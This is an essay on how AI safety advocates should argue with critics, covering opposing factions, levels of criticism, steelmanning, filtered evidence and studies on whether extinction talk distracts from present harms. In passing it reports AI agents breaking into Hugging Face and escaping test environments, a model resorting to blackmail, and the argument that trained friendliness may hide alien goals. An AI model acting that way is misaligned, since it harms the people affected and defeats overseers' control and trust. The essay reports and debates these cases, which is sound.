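# How AI safety advocates should criticise their opponents

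## Who AI safety advocates argue with, and what counts as criticism or politics

AI safety advocates are people who publicly argue for reducing catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An opponent here is anyone who publicly rejects the advocates' claims or policies, for whatever reason. Advocates disagree about whether to answer opponents patiently, attack them, befriend them or campaign against them.

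The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). The heads of both companies then called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

### What advocates claim and ask for

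The usual reference point is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and rank the problem alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the technique behind current AI, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

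The sentence contains no probability, no date, no policy and no account of how AI would kill anyone, so a person can sign it and still oppose every law that advocates propose.

The policies vary widely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Senator Bernie Sanders now wants an immediate pause until scientists have set safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in every domain) and a treaty with China. Anthropic pays for campaigns for binding rules on the leading labs while continuing to build AI. Someone can object to a treaty with China without disputing the 2023 sentence, so an advocate who replies with arguments about extinction hasn't addressed the objection.

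Even the word "safety" causes confusion, because it has four meanings in AI politics, according to Gage's field guide *The AI Factions*. Advocates use it for extinction risk, AI ethics critics for freedom from bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters for the protection of children. Technology investors on the right take it to mean regulatory capture, or rules that established firms obtain to keep competitors out.

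### Five groups of opponents

Some opponents are researchers who doubt the risk. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio. Forlini (2026) interviewed him in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. LeCun was not alarmed. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, he says the agents did what their operators had asked and got out of their test environments because engineers had designed the environments badly.

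Other doubters concede more. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and contrast their view of AI as a "normal" technology with "both utopian and dystopian visions" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. The profession as a whole does not lean clearly one way either. According to Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, about a third of roughly 800 published AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

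Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, try to sort this group into "denialists", who dismiss the dangers, and "skeptics", who accept some danger but doubt its extent. The problem is that this distinction depends on what a person concludes rather than how carefully they reached the conclusion. Someone who studied the case for years and concluded that there was no danger would still count as a denialist. The survey also sorts objections by the kind of mistaken thinking they involve, which assumes that they are mistaken.

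AI ethics critics want society to deal first with the harm that AI does today, such as biased hiring and facial recognition systems, mass surveillance, exploited workers and the environmental cost of data centres. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is the best known of them. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Marx (2026) ranks the environmental damage that AI companies do above any threat from rogue machines. Many of these critics also want tighter control of AI companies, but they reject the safety advocates' ranking of the dangers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace this friction through the reaction to the 2023 pause letter.

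Accelerationists and the investors allied with them oppose regulation itself. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI. They believe that AI will bring medical advances and higher living standards, so any delay will cause deaths that the technology would have prevented. They also argue that only the largest firms can afford to comply with heavy rules, and that if the United States slows down, China wins. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* notes that Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among its enemies. Andreessen also co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates).

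Advocates also argue with the AI companies that accept the risk and build anyway. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls. Smith reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and that Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Smith can think of two reasons to build it anyway: the belief that someone else will if you don't, and the hope that it will make you immortal if it doesn't kill you. The first is the one that advocates have to answer, since it implies that if a careful company stops, a careless one will do the work instead.

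The last group is fellow advocates who favour a different strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, want to shut AI development down. Holden Karnofsky, who founded the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic. Gage describes Anthropic as the flashpoint between these camps, "hypocrite to some, best hope to others". Karnofsky was already criticising MIRI in 2012, in a post that Justen calls cutting in *A guide to the AI tribes*. His own organisation was then very sceptical of AI safety work, but it later became one of the field's main funders. Advocates therefore have reason not to write off today's critics.

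The groups are better for classifying positions than for classifying people. Amodei signed the 2023 statement and runs a company that builds what he warns about, and Yudkowsky's camp sees him as a fellow advocate with the wrong plan. OpenAI's leaders are split. Altman signed the statement, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future with Andreessen.

### Five levels of criticism

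A critic can attack an opponent's argument, conduct, motive or character, or try to remove the opponent from office or influence. A critic could do any of these if, for example, the head of a chip company told a conference that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar claim in October 2026, when he said that talk of wiping out humanity is "an effective tactic to convince investors" of a technology's power. On the same day Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called such warnings "cheap" and "made up". NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports both remarks.

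An advocate could reply to the invented executive in any of these ways:

1. Argument: "Warnings like these lead to calls for pauses, which cost AI companies money. They make a terrible sales pitch."
2. Conduct: "Your own company sells a product for containing AI agents that misbehave, and opposes strict rules for them."
3. Motive: "You say this because a slowdown would cut your chip sales."
4. Character: "You are a reckless man who would say anything for money."
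5. Removal: "Your board should dismiss you, and ministers should stop taking your advice."

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes the same reply to the argument, and adds that the warnings could spoil the labs' plans to sell shares to the public. Even LeCun, who thinks the warnings are false, calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable. But the reply is weaker than it looks, because Ng's claim concerns investors and regulators more than customers. A message that frightens the public might still impress a fund manager. The investor Steve Eisman goes further in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. He thinks the companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want a crisis that will lead to regulation that protects them. An advocate can answer Eisman better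 by pointing to signatories such as Hinton and Bengio, academics who were not running AI companies when they signed, and by saying that a warning can be both useful to the speaker and true.

Anyone can check an opponent's conduct, because it is on record. For example, La Gazette France's *Dangers de l'IA* reports that Nvidia opposes strict regulation and advises its customers to buy its new device for confining errant agents. This shows that Nvidia treats misbehaving agents as a real problem, but not that it privately expects extinction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, can consistently say that agents need to be confined and that civilisation is not about to end.

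Motive is harder to establish, because we have to infer what a person intends from what they stand to gain. Nearly everyone in this debate stands to gain something. Chip makers profit from fast growth, AI labs may profit from rules that shut out rivals, and Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can expect book deals and podcast appearances, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. An interest alone therefore cannot establish that someone is arguing in bad faith, that is, for a purpose other than the stated one and without regard to whether their claims are true. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy illustrate the difficulty. They promise at the start to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

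Motive matters when listeners have to take someone's word. Outsiders cannot inspect a lab's unpublished test results, so they can reasonably ask what the lab gains by reporting those results. But they can weigh a public argument without knowing anything about the person who made it.

A reply about motive also works only against a critic who has that motive, and critics of almost every kind make the sales-pitch claim. Richard Seymour, writing from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that company insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and distracting from damage already under way. Pointing to chip sales doesn't answer Seymour, but the reply about pauses and lost revenue would at least engage with what he wrote.

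Criticism of character generalises from what someone said or did to what sort of person they are. LeCun, in the interview with Forlini, called Amodei "deluded". After Coxon resigned, some of his critics claimed without real evidence that he was a Democratic operative, and one described him as an entry-level employee although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus defended Coxon and corrected the record in the same article in which he rejected Coxon's forecast, which is one of the clearest examples in this debate of separating criticism of a claim from criticism of the person who made it.

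Removing someone changes who makes the decisions, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. In 2023 two OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, voted to dismiss Altman, who was back within five days. Trying to remove someone doesn't have to imply any of the lower charges. Voters can throw out a legislator they consider honest and decent but wrong. Tone is a separate matter. Ng's word "ridiculous" is a rude comment on an argument, and a polite letter can ask a board to dismiss someone.

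### Where politics begins

Here, "political tactics" means choosing what to say or do for its effect on power, coalitions or elections rather than its value as evidence. The distinction is hard to apply because one act can serve both purposes.

An advocate who supports a bill is engaged in politics in the everyday sense, because they want to change the law. Their testimony can still be as candid as a seminar paper, giving the reasons that actually convince them and admitting the weak points.

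It is less clear whether simplifying a message counts as politics. The 2023 statement is a simplification, and the Center for AI Safety openly said that one aim was "to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take the most severe risks seriously. That is coalition-building, but it also gives non-experts evidence, since they learn something from the fact that Hinton and Bengio are worried. Numbers raise the same doubt. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His allies see this as an honest report of what he believes, while Big Technology objects that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. A fair test for any simplification is whether listeners who later learned the details would feel informed or misled, but people will disagree about the result.

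An attack advertisement is more politics than criticism. Its sponsors choose the content for its effect on votes, so if a candidate's record on AI bores voters, the advertisement can be about something else. Some groups state their political aims openly. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) quotes Guardrails Alliance, a committee that campaigns against candidates friendly to the AI industry, as wanting "to make AI money politically toxic". That may be a worthy aim, but voters can't learn from it whether AI is dangerous.

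The three acts change different things. The bill changes a rule, the advertisement changes who holds office, and the other act changes what listeners know. Advocates who say "we should stay out of politics" often mean only the advertisement, while those who answer "everything is political" usually mean the bill.

Advocates hold roughly four positions on how to criticise opponents. Some want to state every serious objection in terms its holders would accept, and then answer it. Others want blunt public criticism of AI companies, including those that present themselves as careful. A third group wants less hostility between the sides so that they can still make deals, and a fourth wants to fight elections openly. Which of them is right depends largely on four disputed questions: whether opponents argue in good faith, what kind of argument persuades people, whether AI can avoid becoming a partisan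 issue, and whether talk of extinction encourages violence.

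## The case for answering critics' strongest arguments

Some AI safety advocates think they should look for the best objections to their views, state them fairly and answer them in public. They often call this steelmanning. A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument, in a form its holders would accept. The case for steelmanning rests on how people find out that they are wrong, and on what listeners can learn from someone who has already picked a side.

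### Why advocates need good opponents

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." An unpopular opinion may be true, he argued, or it may be mostly false and still contain some truth the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely right, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

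Mill thought people couldn't know the other side of an argument just by learning objections from their own teachers, who present them together with the refutations. He thought people should hear the objections from someone who believes them or, if no such person exists, invent the best case a devil's advocate could make. By this standard, an advocate who has encountered Yann LeCun's views only in Eliezer Yudkowsky's replies doesn't know them.

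Yudkowsky described the opposite habit in his essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" (2007). He wrote that in a political fight "arguments are soldiers". People feel they must support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, because conceding a point feels like treachery. An advocate in this frame of mind won't point out the flaws in a popular but weak argument for AI risk. The essay's aim is narrower than its title suggests, since Yudkowsky was mainly advising writers not to use political examples when their subject is something else. He said he wasn't asking anyone to be apolitical, and the essay doesn't cover whether advocates should campaign for a law.

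In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander calls methods of winning a dispute symmetric if they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, as violence and slick rhetoric do. Logical debate is asymmetric, because on average it works better for the side that is right. Advocates who rely on symmetric methods win only when they happen to have more money or talent, and the AI industry will usually have more money.

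MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* illustrates the same idea with two clowns, one who believes that 2+2=4 and one who believes that 2+2=5. Mocking the clown works equally well against both, but "what you said implies 0=1" works only against the second. We can compare methods by dividing the probability that a method persuades people if the claim is true by the probability that it persuades them if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, being persuaded by the method gives you no evidence about whether the claim is true.

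Alexander limited his argument to conversations between two people who both want to talk, respect each other, stick to an agreed subject and aren't performing for a crowd. A television debate about extinction meets almost none of these conditions, so his argument supports patient exchanges with opponents more than it supports debating them everywhere. He also admitted that the method is slow, which is awkward for advocates who think they have only a few years.

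### What listeners learn from selected evidence

In "The Bottom Line" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of one box hires a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that this box has the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that support the claim. Every sign may be real, but the arguer would have reached the same conclusion whatever the signs were. This is filtered evidence, meaning evidence reported by someone who chooses which findings the listener hears.

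A calculation shows how much the filter matters. Suppose a test of an AI system gives an alarming result with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. A listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is low.

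The first reporter, who publishes everything, runs one test and gets an alarming result. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds become 1 to 2 and the listener's belief rises to 33%.

The second reporter runs three tests and shows only one alarming result, if there is one. The listener therefore learns only that at least one of the three tests was alarming. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if the risk is high and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 if it is low. The ratio is 0.992/0.784, or about 1.27, so the listener's belief that the risk is high rises to just 24%. The table extends the example to other cases.

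| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The only test was alarming | 2 | 33% |
| The reporter picked an alarming result from three tests | 1.27 | 24% |
| The reporter picked an alarming result from ten tests | 1.006 | 20.1% |
| All three results: one alarming, two reassuring | 0.22 | 5% |
| All three results: all alarming | 8 | 67% |

The second reporter has said nothing false, but a listener who doesn't know about the other two tests will put the probability at 33% when they should put it at 24%. If those tests were reassuring, the full record supports only 5%.

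Filtering also hurts reporters who don't do it. If listeners think there is an even chance that they are dealing with the first kind of reporter or the second, an alarming result should move them only to about 27%. The honest reporter has lost nearly half of the effect because of what other people do. (Real tests are messier than this. Several tests of one AI system tend to go wrong together, and outsiders rarely know how many results a company has kept to itself.)

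Arguments work much like test results. If an advocate only mentions considerations that favour their conclusion, a sensible listener will discount all of them. If the advocate also volunteers the objection that worries them most, the listener has some reason to think that nothing worse is missing. Feeble objections don't provide that reassurance, because choosing them is another way of filtering the arguments. This is the main reason to insist on the strongest ones. Psychologists have also tested whether messages that mention and answer objections persuade more people, but an advocate who wants listeners to have accurate beliefs has reason to write such messages whether or not they are more persuasive.

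### How advocates have answered critics

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk urging people to doubt the assumptions behind AI safety work. MIRI replied to 22 of his objections, half about AI itself and half about the people who worry about it. One objection was that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, as in Australia's failed campaign against emus in the 1930s, when the birds outmanoeuvred the army. MIRI answered that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side, as they did when people moved from clubbing rats to trapping and poisoning them.

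Cegłowski had asked how people who can't build a secure webcam could program ethics into a machine correctly on the first try. In its reply, MIRI also conceded that this was a good reason not to attempt it, and pointed to research on error-tolerant AI with limited tasks. MIRI ended with five propositions whose refutation would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski, which gave critics specific claims to argue against. One was that AI could improve itself in a loop with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years".

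It was weaker on what it called outside-view arguments, such as the point that most people who predicted a radical transformation of the world were wrong. MIRI distrusted these arguments because they work equally well against correct but unusual views. For example, the agronomist Norman Borlaug would have sounded absurd if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. That objection is fair, but a history of failed prophecies still gives us a starting estimate before we look at the details, as MIRI partly granted.

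Roman Yampolskiy surveyed sceptics' arguments in 2021 and produced a longer survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean in 2023. The second survey contains some good answers. For example, some sceptics say that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean reply that people are already spending heavily on the journey, so a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

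Other answers miss the point of the objection. One objection holds that catastrophe requires a long chain of events, and that breaking any link would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm, but that doesn't address whether the chain could be broken. Another holds that safety research is futile before anyone understands advanced AI, like designing airbags before cars. They point to the many papers that safety researchers have published, including Yampolskiy's own, but the quantity of research won't persuade a sceptic who thinks it is futile.

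They also quote Cegłowski's objection about the simplicity of current AI systems from MIRI's paraphrase. Readers get the critic's argument in his opponent's words, which is the practice Mill warned about.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use a method that makes such slips easier to catch. They noticed that critics mostly write in newspapers and on social media, so they turned three popular arguments into numbered premises and tested each one. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so this is not a neutral jury.)

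One of the three arguments is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight. We have other reasons to reduce those failings, so we needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this depends on what "human failings" means. If it means specific errors, some dangerous paths may not involve any, for example when separate research groups each act sensibly but their results combine badly. If it means every decision that leads to harm, the first premise is true of all technology and no longer supports the conclusion. They accept that reducing ordinary human error would prevent many serious harms.

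Another argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised it as "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once someone has built a superintelligence, since it could probably get round them. But they note that the 2023 pause letter applied the critics' principle at an earlier checkpoint. An advocate who dismissed Pinker as naive would miss that they both want the option of not building a dangerous AI.

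Swoboda and colleagues say that matching exactly what any critic wrote matters little to them, and they don't attribute the finished arguments to anyone. A steelman needs the approval of someone who holds the view, and it isn't clear that these arguments would get it. This problem is clearest in the third argument, about distraction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors made this objection in June 2023 under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords took a similar view. The Lords accepted that catastrophe was possible but said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

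In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, talk of extinction has four effects: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about future systems. Their main reply is that most of these effects have other causes. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy, usually by playing down risks.

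A stronger version of the objection needs fewer assumptions. Legislators have time for only a few AI bills. Companies would rather face rules about systems nobody has built than rules about products they sell now. Extinction warnings give legislators a respectable reason to begin with future systems, so people rejected by biased hiring software wait longer for help. This version doesn't assume that any advocate is dishonest or that any voter has stopped caring about bias. It also fits a complaint from the global South in the Digital Compact paper, which asks whose livelihood is at stake when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk.

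In its 2017 reply, MIRI addressed the distraction objection in a few sentences. It predicted, without giving data, that attention to one danger would "probably" attract attention to related ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how great their impact would be.

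People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Headlines about existential risk made them see AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection is right, the same headlines should also lower concern about immediate harms. The next table shows their effect on that concern, compared with the control group. The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

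| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
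| Their likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven estimates point away from distraction. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An advocate who cites the paper's title and leaves out that drop is filtering evidence. But a rough calculation from Study 3's published figures puts the true effect on perceived impact between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. The two studies differed in that half of the Study 2 sample was British and each Study 2 participant rated only one statement per category.

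Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before they collected data, so readers can see how many comparisons they planned and discount a result that could be due to chance. Preregistration is the practical remedy for the second reporter's trick. The study's results don't vindicate MIRI either. Only one of the positive effects is statistically solid, so an advocate can't claim that extinction warnings *increase* concern about present harms.

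The experiments also measured opinions immediately after people had read five headlines. The stronger objection is about legislators. Hoes worded her claim carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

For evidence about policy and money, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says that he is closer to the safety camp. He looked at five kinds of evidence:

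- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, months after extinction warnings had become front-page news. The UK's AI Safety Summit points the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with matters connected to existential risk.
- **Searches.** Grunewald estimated how Google searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms. For ten of them he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. It was clearly positive for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and negative for "copyright" and, slightly, "AI ethics".
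- **Followers.** Prominent AI ethics critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.
- **Environmentalism.** Climate change doesn't seem to have made rich countries neglect air pollution. Grunewald put little weight on the comparison, because few people care about present environmental damage and dismiss the climate.

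He called each strand weak by itself. The search model assumes that no hidden factor drives interest in both kinds of risk, which is hard to believe when a single product launch can prompt coverage of both. Foundations also take months to change their priorities, so grants from 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings spread.

California provides a more direct test of the claim about legislators. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right, though California is only one state.

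Attention to AI as a whole grew enormously after 2022, so present harms could gain searches, followers and grants while their share of attention fell relative to extinction. Nobody has measured what would have happened without the warnings. The trade-off is also sometimes real. Swoboda and colleagues concede that someone worried about bias might put cleaning up training data first, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless. The fair answer to a critic is therefore that experiments have found no consistent loss of public concern, that the policy record up to 2024 mostly counts against the objection, and that the claim about legislators' time remains largely untested.

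### False balance and the cost of replying

Answering critics can make bad arguments look respectable. If an advocate gives every objection equal space, the audience may conclude that experts are evenly divided when they aren't. Mill thought some subjects, such as mathematics, don't need two sides, but extinction from AI does because AI researchers disagree about it. Large numbers put the risk at 10% or more and large numbers put it lower, so neither camp can treat the other as a fringe.

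In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the two sides still don't carry equal burdens of proof. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. NASA's managers told investigators that they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Seven people died on *Challenger*. Price thinks that with eight billion lives at stake, anyone who wants to ignore the risk from AI needs an exceptionally strong case, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had one.

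The principle is sound, but it concerns how much attention a risk deserves and doesn't make a weak argument for the risk any stronger. Price himself points out that someone could use it to block any project by imagining a big enough catastrophe. He answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Sceptics dispute those probabilities, so advocates still have to answer their objections. Advocates can do this without pretending to be undecided. They can say that an objection lowers their estimate a little, explain why, and keep their conclusion.

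Price also shows that this approach can still be severe. He calls *Nature*'s dismissiveness "little short of reckless". But he chose to criticise an editorial partly to target an institution rather than named people, and he says he isn't taking a side on whether the risk is real.

Replying also takes far more work than objecting. *Nature* asserted in one editorial that extinction talk distracts people, and the first experimental test of that claim took nearly two years and 10,800 participants. Nobody can do that for every objection. After his own review, Grunewald thought the distraction debate wasn't important, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about distraction. This suggests that advocates should answer the objections that would change their conclusion if they were right, and link to existing answers for the rest. But if advocates alone decide which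 objections count, they become the filter again, so critics should have a say too.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic safety concepts and that the least familiar are also the least concerned. This could be because sceptics haven't done the reading, as some advocates may feel, in which case explaining the concepts could persuade them. It could equally be because people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading about them, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

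### What happened to two critics from inside the field

Advocates can answer the strongest objections only if someone is willing to publish them. In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both researched existential risk, released "Democratising Risk", which argued that their field lacked a rigorous and safe methodology and depended too much on a few wealthy donors. Cremer then described how they had written it, and her account casts doubt on the idea that the field welcomes criticism.

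Cremer and her co-author wrote 28 versions of the paper and showed it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Several people thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

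William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied publicly that reading this pained him. He said he would be excited to fund detailed critical work on the movement's ideas, and invited people to send him proposals within weeks.

The account comes from one side and names none of the people who applied the pressure, so outsiders can't check it. Some reviewers may have opposed the paper because they thought it was poor. Cremer and Kemp thought that reviewers demanded far more proof from them than from authors with orthodox views, but anyone whose paper is contested may be tempted to think that. They also said that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Even groundless fears do damage, though, because researchers who believe that criticism will end their careers don't publish it. If enough researchers hold back, advocates who find few serious objections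 in print can't conclude that few exist.

MacAskill's offer to pay for criticism of his own movement was the right kind of response, but he is one of its leading figures, so the offer doesn't remove the dependence that the two were complaining about. Critics would be safer with funding from someone who has no stake in their conclusions.

### The complaint that there is no standard argument

Opponents also have a practical complaint, that "there is no standard argument to respond to", as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics tell them that it will help destroy the world. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, as the closest thing they could find to a canonical case.

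The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, which will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. As evidence, they list incidents such as an AI model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that this evidence doesn't fit the claim, because blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. They also object that the theory can explain anything. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour from today's chatbots as weak evidence of good motives, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office.

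The cookie comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody spent months training the colleague to look generous. If companies train AI systems to be friendly, we would expect friendly behaviour whether or not the systems' underlying motives are good. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and friendliness is weak evidence about those motives. But if good behaviour by today's systems can't count against the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares should give their critics an observation that would, preferably one we could make before a superintelligence exists.

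The two sides also disagree about whether engineers can learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people get only one try, because an AI capable of killing everyone must already be safe when it first has the chance. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, where people can watch and correct them. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that period will last long enough and whether AIs will behave during it as they would later.

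A commenter called S.K. went through the essay line by line on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. S.K. denies that the book's argument is hard to find and summarises it chapter by chapter in a few paragraphs. In response to the essay's point about evidence, S.K. argues that we unsurprisingly don't catch existing AIs trying to take over, because none of them could do so or survive without people. S.K. adds that human-like motives wouldn't be reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide.

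When Barnett and colleagues' essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader complained that they had attacked a weak version of the case. This reader thought the word "alien" was unnecessary, because a superintelligence pursuing *any* goal that left out part of what people value would be disastrous. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the revised argument, so it was no longer theirs. The second reader was right about steelmanning, since an argument's holders have to accept the improved version. But refuting Yudkowsky and Soares's book would leave other advocates' arguments unanswered, which limits what Barnett and colleagues can claim.

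Their complaint is stronger than S.K. allows. One of MIRI's five propositions of 2017 was that there are strong economic incentives to build agents that more or less maximise whatever objective their makers assign. In S.K.'s summary of the 2025 book, the danger is that training gives AIs goals other than the ones their makers intended. These are different arguments, and a critic who had spent years refuting the first would have found in 2025 that advocates were making another. Advocates are entitled to change their minds as AI changes, but they would be much easier to answer if they published their premises as a dated list, as MIRI did for Cegłowski, and recorded which ones they have since dropped and why.

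## The case for blunt public criticism

A published list of premises helps critics only if advocates list what they really believe, and some advocates think many of their colleagues wouldn't. In their view, people who privately want AI development to stop are publicly asking for safety reports and voluntary standards, and politicians conclude that the danger is modest.

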